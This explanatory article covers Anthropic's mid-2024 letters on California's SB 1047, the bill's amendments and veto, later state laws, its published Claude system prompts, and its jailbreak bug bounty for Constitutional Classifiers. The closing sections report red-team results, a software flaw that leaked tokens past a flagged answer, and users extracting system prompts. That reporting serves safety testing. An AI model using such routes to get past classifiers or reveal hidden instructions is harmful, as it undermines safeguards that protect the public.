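# Anthropic, July to September 2024: the SB 1047 letters, John Schulman's arrival and Claude Enterprise

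## Anthropic and California's AI safety bill in July 2024

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can then converse, write or program. In the third quarter of 2024 it took a public position on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. That quarter Anthropic also hired John Schulman, a co-founder of its rival OpenAI, let outsiders see and attack more of its work, and began selling a version of Claude for large organisations.

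### The company

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who runs it. By July 2024 it was selling the Claude 3 models, released in March, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June. In a letter to a California legislator that month, Anthropic (2024) said its systems had millions of users and that it had hundreds of employees in the state. Its investors included Amazon and Google, according to Pasricha's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*.

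Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against the financial interests of its stockholders. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic conceded in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form permits directors to weigh the two but does little to make them do it. To address this, it created a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect some of the directors, and the original plan was for it to elect a majority within four years. That transition was still under way in July 2024. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) was still reporting a termination power of this kind in June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially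 to sell shares to the public.

In the same account of the Trust, Anthropic argued that commercial success mostly helps its mission, because good safety research needs frontier models (the most capable of their day) to work on, and sales help pay for them.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Before it took a position on SB 1047, Anthropic had adopted its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and version 1.0 still applied in July 2024. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company put its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much to the risk. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as its use to make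 biological weapons, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic promised not to train a level 3 model until its security was good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. It also promised not to deploy one until experts had tried hard to get the model to help cause a catastrophe and failed. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause. To detect when a model was nearing level 3, it would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and every three months regardless. It aimed for the tests to give a warning early enough to leave a sixfold margin before the danger point.

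These were serious commitments on paper, and by July 2024 Anthropic had applied them to two major product launches. But the policy gave nobody outside the company power to penalise a breach. An internal officer reported each quarter to the board and the Trust, and the board could amend the policy after consulting the trustees. Anthropic has amended it several times since. A second version took effect in October 2024, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

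### SB 1047 before the August amendments

SB 1047 would have made a plan of this sort a legal duty. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, and by July it was before the Appropriations Committee of the Assembly, the legislature's lower house. When Anthropic wrote its first letter, the current text was the 3 July version, the eighth amended version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

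The bill applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, also produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a state agency could change the two computing thresholds, but the $100 million would only rise with inflation. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. The bill was therefore aimed at the next generation of models.

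A developer was also responsible for copies of its model that other people had altered, as long as their fine-tuning stayed below the 3 × 10^25 threshold. The committee doubted that any developer could take responsibility for such copies. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on some 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Yet OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. Someone else could therefore change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning needed to end the original developer's responsibility. The committee left the problem to the state agency, which could later lower the threshold if evidence justified it.

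The harm to be prevented had its own definition. "Critical harm" meant one of the following, if a covered model or an altered copy caused or enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model gave precise instructions;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
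- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not count information that people could get from other sources. It put no number on "mass casualties", and its threshold for financial damage was far lower than that of Anthropic's RSP, which dealt with catastrophes on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to name specific tests and the results that would count as good enough. It had to explain how the tests allowed for later modifications of the model, and describe them in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. It also had to set out the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the SSP itself. Senior staff had to ensure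 that the company followed the SSP as written, and the company had to review it every year.

The SSP had to meet one standard, which was that following it would give "reasonable assurance" that the developer's models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined reasonable assurance only as something less than full or practical certainty. Regulators and courts would have had to decide how much less, with little science to guide them. Anthropic had written in its own RSP that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. A developer would have had to choose its tests before training, then defend them as sufficient for a model that did not yet exist.

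The bill also barred developers from putting a covered model to commercial or public use if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer had to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of a model's first release and every year after that, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate. From 2028 it also had to hire an outside auditor each year. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Safety incidents included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting on its own in a way no user had asked for, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

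Developers would have sent their certificates, incident reports and SSPs to a new agency, the Frontier Model Division (FMD), under a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and the open-source community. The FMD would have issued guidance that developers had to "consider", published summaries of their filings, charged them fees, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also have proposed jury instructions for judging whether a developer's protocol was weaker than its peers'.

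The Attorney General could sue over any breach of the act, even if no one had been harmed. For violations from 2026 onwards, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or if it posed an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or an imminent threat, the state could mainly impose fines, but Anthropic's first letter was still aimed mainly at enforcement before harm.

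Two other groups of provisions went beyond developers' safety plans. One required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, record how the customer paid and which internet addresses it connected from, and ask whether it planned to train such a model. Operators had to keep these records for seven years and be able to cut off the customer's access. The requirements applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that minimum size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

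The whistleblower rules barred developers and their contractors and subcontractors from silencing or punishing employees who went to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner. An employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the act's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the second case, employees were protected even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill and the company had broken no law.

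### Supporters and opponents by July

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 organisations in support, including AI safety research groups, small AI companies and the Californian arm of a large service workers' union. The 19 opponents were mostly business associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, registered as "Support if Amended", the position Anthropic would take in July. No frontier model developer appeared under its own name on any of the committee's lists.

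The Chamber of Commerce called the requirements vague and in places technically infeasible, and objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. It wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models, also objected. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, its deputy privacy chief told lawmakers that the bill would endanger the open models on which start-ups rely. Wiener wrote to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July in response to its vocal attacks on the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology.

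The committee found the requirements "not onerous" because they resembled what the big developers said they were already doing. It also quoted a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, as saying that a state which waits for concrete harm will almost certainly regulate too late. On 7 August, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "remarkably light-touch" for the size of the risk. They pointed out that it required no licence and did not make developers strictly liable even for a catastrophe.

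### The quarter in dates

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved its amendments to SB 1047 on 15 August, but LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the resulting text under 19 August and a further version under 22 August. Anthropic's page for Claude Enterprise is now dated 10 September, although the press reported the launch on 4 September.

| Date (2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Anthropic and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures announce a fund for AI start-ups |
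| 23 July | Anthropic sends its first letter on SB 1047, "Support if Amended" |
| 5 August | John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, announces his move to Anthropic |
| 8 August | Anthropic expands its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws |
| 15 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee amends SB 1047 and removes the FMD |
| 21 August | Anthropic sends its second letter, to Governor Newsom |
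| 26 August | Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions behind each conversation |
| 4 September | Anthropic launches Claude Enterprise, its version for large organisations |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |

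## Anthropic's two letters: liability after harm or enforcement before it

Anthropic addressed its first letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or court orders against a developer for unsafe practices before any harm has occurred. The fines in the July text of SB 1047 were one example.

Anthropic proposed a "deterrence model" in its place. Each developer of a covered model would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol (SSP), but would decide what went into it. If a fault in the SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

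The state would still have had some power to act before harm occurred. It could have moved against a company that failed to publish or carry out an SSP, that made materially false statements about it, or whose model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But it could not have judged the content of the plan in advance. Anthropic preferred to require companies to publish their plans and follow them, and to hold companies liable if their models caused harm.

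### The argument of the July letter

Anthropic told Wicks that most current models could not yet cause a catastrophe but that, on the trend so far, models very probably would be able to in the near future. It added that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage such risks, so some law was necessary. Lovely (2024) reports in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, thought the bill was skewed towards hypothetical risks. Anthropic argued that its approach to regulation should suit honest sceptics, who could skip precautions against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". This is a weak answer to anyone who believes in the risks, because most of the peril would fall on people other than the sceptics.

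Anthropic also argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, citing its experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Dario Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic concluded that companies needed to experiment and that detailed rules might lock the industry into poor methods. But people can recognise a hopeless plan without knowing which plan is best. If a developer ran no tests at all for help with biological weapons, the state could not act under the deterrence model until a catastrophe was imminent.

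The deterrence model also needs a benchmark, because a court would have to decide whether an SSP fell short of "best practices or relevant standards". Anthropic expected these to emerge as companies published and revised their plans. If they emerged before a catastrophe occurred, a judge would have more guidance than a regulator had in 2024.

Anthropic expected the proposed Frontier Model Division (FMD) to regulate badly, because it would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models, and might follow a political agenda or harm start-ups. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Vox that Anthropic's plan was like forbidding the drug regulator to require clinical trials. The comparison is a little unfair, because drug regulators have decades of trials to learn from, and Anthropic accepted that prescriptive rules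 often work in mature industries such as aerospace. However, a government can hire people who have built frontier models, and developers would only have had to "consider" the FMD's guidance. Anthropic thought developers would still feel pressure to follow it, because they could be sued before any harm occurred.

The last step in the argument was that liability would make developers use their knowledge of their models to prevent harm. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court blames the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic inferred that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Developers know their models better than any official does, so liability gives them a reason to find the precautions that work, as long as they can pay for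 the damage.

### A catastrophe larger than the company

Suppose a developer is worth $5 billion and its model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $400 billion in damage. The expected loss to society is 1 per cent of $400 billion, or $4 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1 per cent of $5 billion, or $50 million.

Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and halves the risk, saving society $2 billion in expectation but the developer only $25 million. Even if the courts never make a mistake, a developer that cares only about money won't take it, although its benefit to society is twenty times its cost.

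The precaution lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, so it pays for itself only if the developer stands to lose at least $20 billion. Liability therefore works better on rich companies than on poor ones, and better for accidents whose damages a company can afford. Several billion-dollar accidents would give developers reason to improve before anything worse happened, but liability will have done little to prevent the $400 billion accident if that is the first serious one.

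The fines in the July bill would not have closed this gap on their own. The maximum fine for a first violation with a $100 million model was $10 million, and even a developer certain to pay it would have saved only $35 million by spending $100 million. Enforcement before harm would have had to work mostly through audits, sworn certificates and the larger fines for repeat violations.

Compulsory insurance could do better. If the law required cover for the full $400 billion and insurers priced the risk accurately, the precaution would cut the premium from about $4 billion to $2 billion, and the developer would willingly pay for it. Any required cover above $20 billion would make the precaution worthwhile. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on, and a $4 billion premium would consume most of a $5 billion company. Insurers would also have to inspect and judge the developer's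 safety work, so private firms would end up doing much of what Anthropic did not trust the FMD to do. Anthropic did not address insolvency in July. In August it mentioned insurance regulation as one possible incentive, without saying how much cover a developer should carry.

### What the legislature accepted

Lovely reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. When the committee amended the bill on 15 August, Wiener said the changes did not reflect "100%" of what Anthropic had requested, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

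In its July letter, Anthropic made six main requests and nine that it called minor. The table compares them with *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, one of the bill's sponsors, and with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses had passed by 29 August. The first six rows cover the main requests.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result | The bill after amendment |
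|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored SSPs, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly | Fines on developers for unsafe practice only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions for any violation |
| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Adopted | Courts would consider its quality, how well the developer followed it and how it compared with those of its peers |
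| Abolish the FMD and let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models | Adopted | No FMD, but the agency would also issue safety guidance and binding rules for auditors |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing of computing power and AI models | Adopted | No pricing rules |
| Drop the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters | Refused | The checks stayed |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the SSP | Refused | Protection still covered reports of any dangerous model, even if the company had broken no law |
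| Expect less precision and repeatability in tests | Partly | No need to specify exact tests before training, but records had to let others repeat them |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before its developer has met the testing duties | Adopted | An exemption for reasonable evaluation |
| Remove criminal penalties and the word "perjury" | Adopted | Statements of compliance with no new criminal liability |
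| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" and delete its catch-all clause | Partly | The catch-all stayed, but safety duties gave way where they conflicted with a federal contract |
| Publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the FMD | Adopted | Publication, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly | Contractors stayed in, but could use the developer's internal reporting process |
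| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly | A $10 million threshold without the 10 per cent rule |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Partly | No mention of either remedy |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Refused | 72 hours |

By this count the legislature adopted six requests, met six in part and refused three. Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway" between its own version and the original. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, objected in 2025 that Anthropic had obtained far more, and counted five requests met, three partly met and one refused. His figures add up to nine, the number of minor requests, and leave out the six main ones, two of which the legislature refused. Across all fifteen requests, "halfway" is fair, though it slightly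 understates what Anthropic obtained.

But Anthropic did well on the request it cared about most. A developer could no longer be fined for a poor SSP unless harm or an imminent threat followed. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which Calvin called the most common standard in existing liability law. The legislature went further than Anthropic had asked in one respect. A company that simply failed to publish its SSP would also escape a fine, and the Attorney General would have to seek a court order instead.

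### The letter to Newsom

Amodei signed the second letter, which went to the governor on 21 August. Anthropic now thought the bill was feasible to comply with and would bring real benefits. Some developers still had no SSP, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. The bill would require developers to have an SSP and be honest about it. It would also make clear that they could share liability for foreseeable misuse, which would push them to invest in the science of reducing risk.

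Anthropic still worried that the auditing requirement might bring back enforcement before harm. Auditors would have to follow binding rules from the Government Operations Agency and check compliance with every safety duty in the bill, including the duty of reasonable care. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction over any part of the bill before harm occurred. Anthropic repeated its complaints about the identity checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower provisions, but judged the burdens manageable if the state applied the law judiciously.

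Amodei then wrote that any law on frontier AI should require developers to be open about their safety practices, give them hard incentives to make their plans effective, and avoid burdens that do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. If the law required only disclosure, he argued, a company could publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

### Whether the letter counted as support

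In its August letter, Anthropic wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this. The July letter's subject line had included the words "Support if Amended", while the August letter's gave only the bill's number and author. Samin argued that letters of support in Sacramento are by convention labeled as such in the subject line, and that the governor's staff would not have counted this one. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said at the time that the letter was not an endorsement, so it was not formally one. Anthropic did not break a promise, either. In July it had promised to support the bill only if the legislature made every change, and had said that it "may or may not" support it otherwise.

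According to Lovely, Vox reported that the July letter was "a major disappointment to safety-focused groups". Tegmark called it a cynical manoeuvre, because the amendments covered matters handled by every committee in the legislature and so gave each one another chance to kill the bill. The amended bill nonetheless passed both houses within six weeks of the letter.

Samin went further, alleging that Anthropic had tried to kill the bill and softened its position only under pressure from its own staff. His sources for this are unnamed. He also wrongly claimed that the July letter opposed all pre-harm enforcement and a duty to develop SSPs. The letter explicitly asked for that duty and for limited enforcement of it. He suspected that Anthropic fought the identity checks for the sake of Amazon, its investor and commercial partner. Anthropic's stated reason was that the checks duplicated federal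 requirements.

A defender of the company replied that Anthropic had moved a strong bill that could not become law towards a weaker one that could. This is hard to assess because the weaker bill did not become law either. The August letter probably did help in one way, because in it a frontier developer told the governor that it could accept the bill.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter on the same day. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that the letter argued that Congress should regulate AI and that companies would leave California if the bill passed. Wiener called this a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians. Anthropic agreed that federal law might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. Google, Meta and TechNet, a trade group that included Anthropic, also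 opposed the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, said on 26 August that California should probably pass it.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main complaint was that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of their actual risk. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model's most basic functions without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

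None of Anthropic's requests would have addressed this complaint. Anthropic had accepted the thresholds and asked only for a power to raise them, which would have left out even more models. Newsom also did not endorse Anthropic's view of enforcement. He wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and called for proactive guardrails and enforceable consequences. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations.

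### SB 53 and the laws of other states

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and in September Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED. Newsom signed it that month, even though it also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The objection to size thresholds was evidently not decisive, at least for a bill with lighter duties.

Those duties were close to what Anthropic had wanted in July 2024. As Anthropic (2025) described SB 53, large developers would write and publish their own safety frameworks, and would face penalties if they did not follow them. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic had requested. The bill also created no Frontier Model Division and did not require identity checks on cloud customers. Its whistleblower protections were broader than Anthropic's 2024 proposal, since they covered serious dangers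 to the public as well as breaches of the law.

SB 53 lacked the liability clause that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The law did not tell courts to weigh the quality of a developer's framework when deciding who should pay for a catastrophe. California adopted the disclosure rules of the deterrence model and left deterrence to existing liability law. Anthropic had warned Newsom about roughly this situation in August 2024, yet it endorsed SB 53. It also asked for more, including a power for regulators to update the rules and greater detail about developers' tests, although in 2024 it had wanted the law to require less detail about tests.

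SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. To comply, Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy, according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The state can penalise a breach of the compliance framework.

Other states have since adopted some of what Anthropic opposed in SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026. When the bill was before the legislature in 2025, Clark warned that its fines were a real risk to smaller companies, though it then applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state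 law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 1047 would have required such audits from 2026.

### The forecasts and Anthropic's position in 2026

In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic saw a trend towards the potential for serious misuse "in as little as 1-3 years". By its own assessment, the low end was about right. In May 2025, nine months after the letter, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger the level 3 safeguards of its RSP. This is evidence only of the potential for misuse, but Anthropic had forecast no more than that, and the three years end in August 2027.

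Anthropic had also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years. That period began in August 2026, and no American state yet dictates what a frontier developer's safety plan must contain. The Illinois audits come closest. The two forecasts were in tension from the start, because under them serious misuse could come a year or more before the state was ready to prescribe precautions.

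Anthropic has been consistent on liability. In April 2026 it opposed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which it called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

Anthropic's position on enforcement has changed less in two years than one might expect. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one. By October it was circulating its own draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according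 to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). In July 2024, Anthropic had also accepted imminent catastrophe as one of the few grounds for enforcement before harm.

The new element was regular examination by independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay these evaluators if the fee did not depend on the findings, and the bill would override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the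 company wanted to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Within days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

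## Published system prompts and the expanded bug bounty

SB 1047 would have required developers to publish their safety plans and hire outside auditors. In August 2024, before the legislature had passed the bill, Anthropic voluntarily published the system prompts behind its Claude apps and invited hackers to attack a safeguard it had not yet released. A company that discloses material such as prompts can leave out anything embarrassing. Adversarial testing such as the bug bounty gives it less control, because a successful attack is hard to dispute, though the company still chooses who does the testing and what they attack.

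### The system prompts

A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's first message. The model processes the two together, so the prompt affects every reply, and the company can change it at any time without retraining the model. In the Claude apps, it supplies current information, such as the date, and encourages certain behaviors.

On 26 August Anthropic published the system prompts for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, all dated 12 July. Alex Albert, its head of developer relations, said that it would log changes to the default prompts on its website and in its mobile apps. AI companies usually treated system prompts as trade secrets, and OpenAI had not disclosed its own, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce*. One reason for secrecy was that users who can read a prompt may find ways around it. The Anthropic researcher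 Amanda Askell had already posted an earlier Claude 3 prompt in March, so SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* was a little generous in calling the August release something no AI provider had done before. The log was new, and its dated versions let readers see what the company has changed.

In *Anthropic Release Notes*, the software developer Willison (2024) picked out several instructions from the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One was "Claude always responds as if it is completely face blind." This stops Claude from identifying people in photographs, though it may discuss someone the user has named. Willison wondered whether Claude might be better with faces outside Anthropic's own apps, where the prompt does not apply. On controversial topics, Claude was to give information "without claiming to be presenting objective facts" and without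 remarking that the topic was sensitive. A third instruction banned the word "Certainly" at the start of a reply. Willison took this kind of rule as a hint that the underlying model had annoying behaviour that Anthropic had tried to correct.

Users could learn from this that some of Claude's limits were company policy and not failures of the technology.

### What readers of the prompts cannot check

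The published prompts applied only to Anthropic's own apps. Other companies that build Claude into their products through the API write their own system prompts, so Anthropic's log would not show the instructions for a bank's chatbot that runs on Claude.

Readers also can't confirm that a published prompt is complete. Users sometimes trick a model into revealing its prompt and can compare the result with the official text, but this is only a partial check. The model can misquote its instructions or make them up, so a mismatch proves little, and a match doesn't rule out further instructions in other conversations.

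A bigger gap is that the published prompts don't show the effects of training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, and the results of that training are in the model's weights, where nobody can simply read them. Outsiders who read a complete prompt would still learn very little about whether Claude is safe, and would mostly learn about its manners and the product.

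Anthropic was still keeping the log in late November 2026. For current models, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses in other chats. This notice, which is missing from a copy of the page from late October, made the disclosure more honest and showed how incomplete it was.

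Rivals have followed to varying degrees. In May 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published the prompts for its chatbot Grok, after what it called an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, but that document describes how the company wants its models to behave and is not the text a model receives before a chat.

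### A bounty on an unreleased safeguard

Anthropic already paid invited researchers to report safety flaws in its released models through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. On 8 August 2024 it extended the scheme, still by invitation only, to a safeguard it had not yet deployed. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The questions would come from high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

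Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's earlier programme seems to contradict this, but many developers' bounties did exclude jailbreaks. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios it was widely recognised that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent".

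The new safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, a system of separate models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and can stop an answer partway through. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the "constitution") and had a language model generate examples of each. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, gives the example of a constitution that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

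*Constitutional Classifiers*, the full paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), describes the test. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and passed it if it scored at least half as well on detail. A jailbreak counted as universal only if all ten answers passed.

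Anthropic gave participants some help that a real attacker would lack by telling them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, letting them resubmit after learning which answers had passed. The advertised total of more than 3,000 hours was below Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), though they warned that participants may have overstated their hours.

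None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six questions to the half-detail standard. When the graders required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across several reports. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, because rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. Investigators traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed this to the deployment, not the classifiers. That is a fair judgement of the method, but the distinction wouldn't matter to an attacker. The mistake was probably one of the bounty's most useful findings.

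### The price of the prototype

Anthropic could not have sold the system that survived the bounty, because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai and took a lot of computing power to run. A safeguard that refused everything would survive any bounty, so a robustness test means little unless we also know how many harmless requests the system blocks.

Anthropic then built a more practical version. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and used 23.7 per cent more computing power. It blocked more than 95 per cent of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Claude alone. This version had faced only automated attacks, as the bounty hunters had attacked the prototype.

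### The public test and later results

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a Claude model guarded by the classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

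The 339 people who got past at least one question had spent roughly 3,700 hours in total, less than the central estimate for the bounty. The public test was easier than a real attack in that the grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic repaired nothing while the test was running. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week.

In May 2025 Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for breaking an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). That programme ended on 18 May, and four days later the company moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. By then Anthropic planned to use the classifiers to help meet the level 3 standard of its RSP.

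*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed later results. It covers tests of the older design and three successors, each with eight questions about weapons. The table shows these results beside those of the two earlier tests.

| System under attack | Effort by testers | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 bounty | About 4,700 hours | None |
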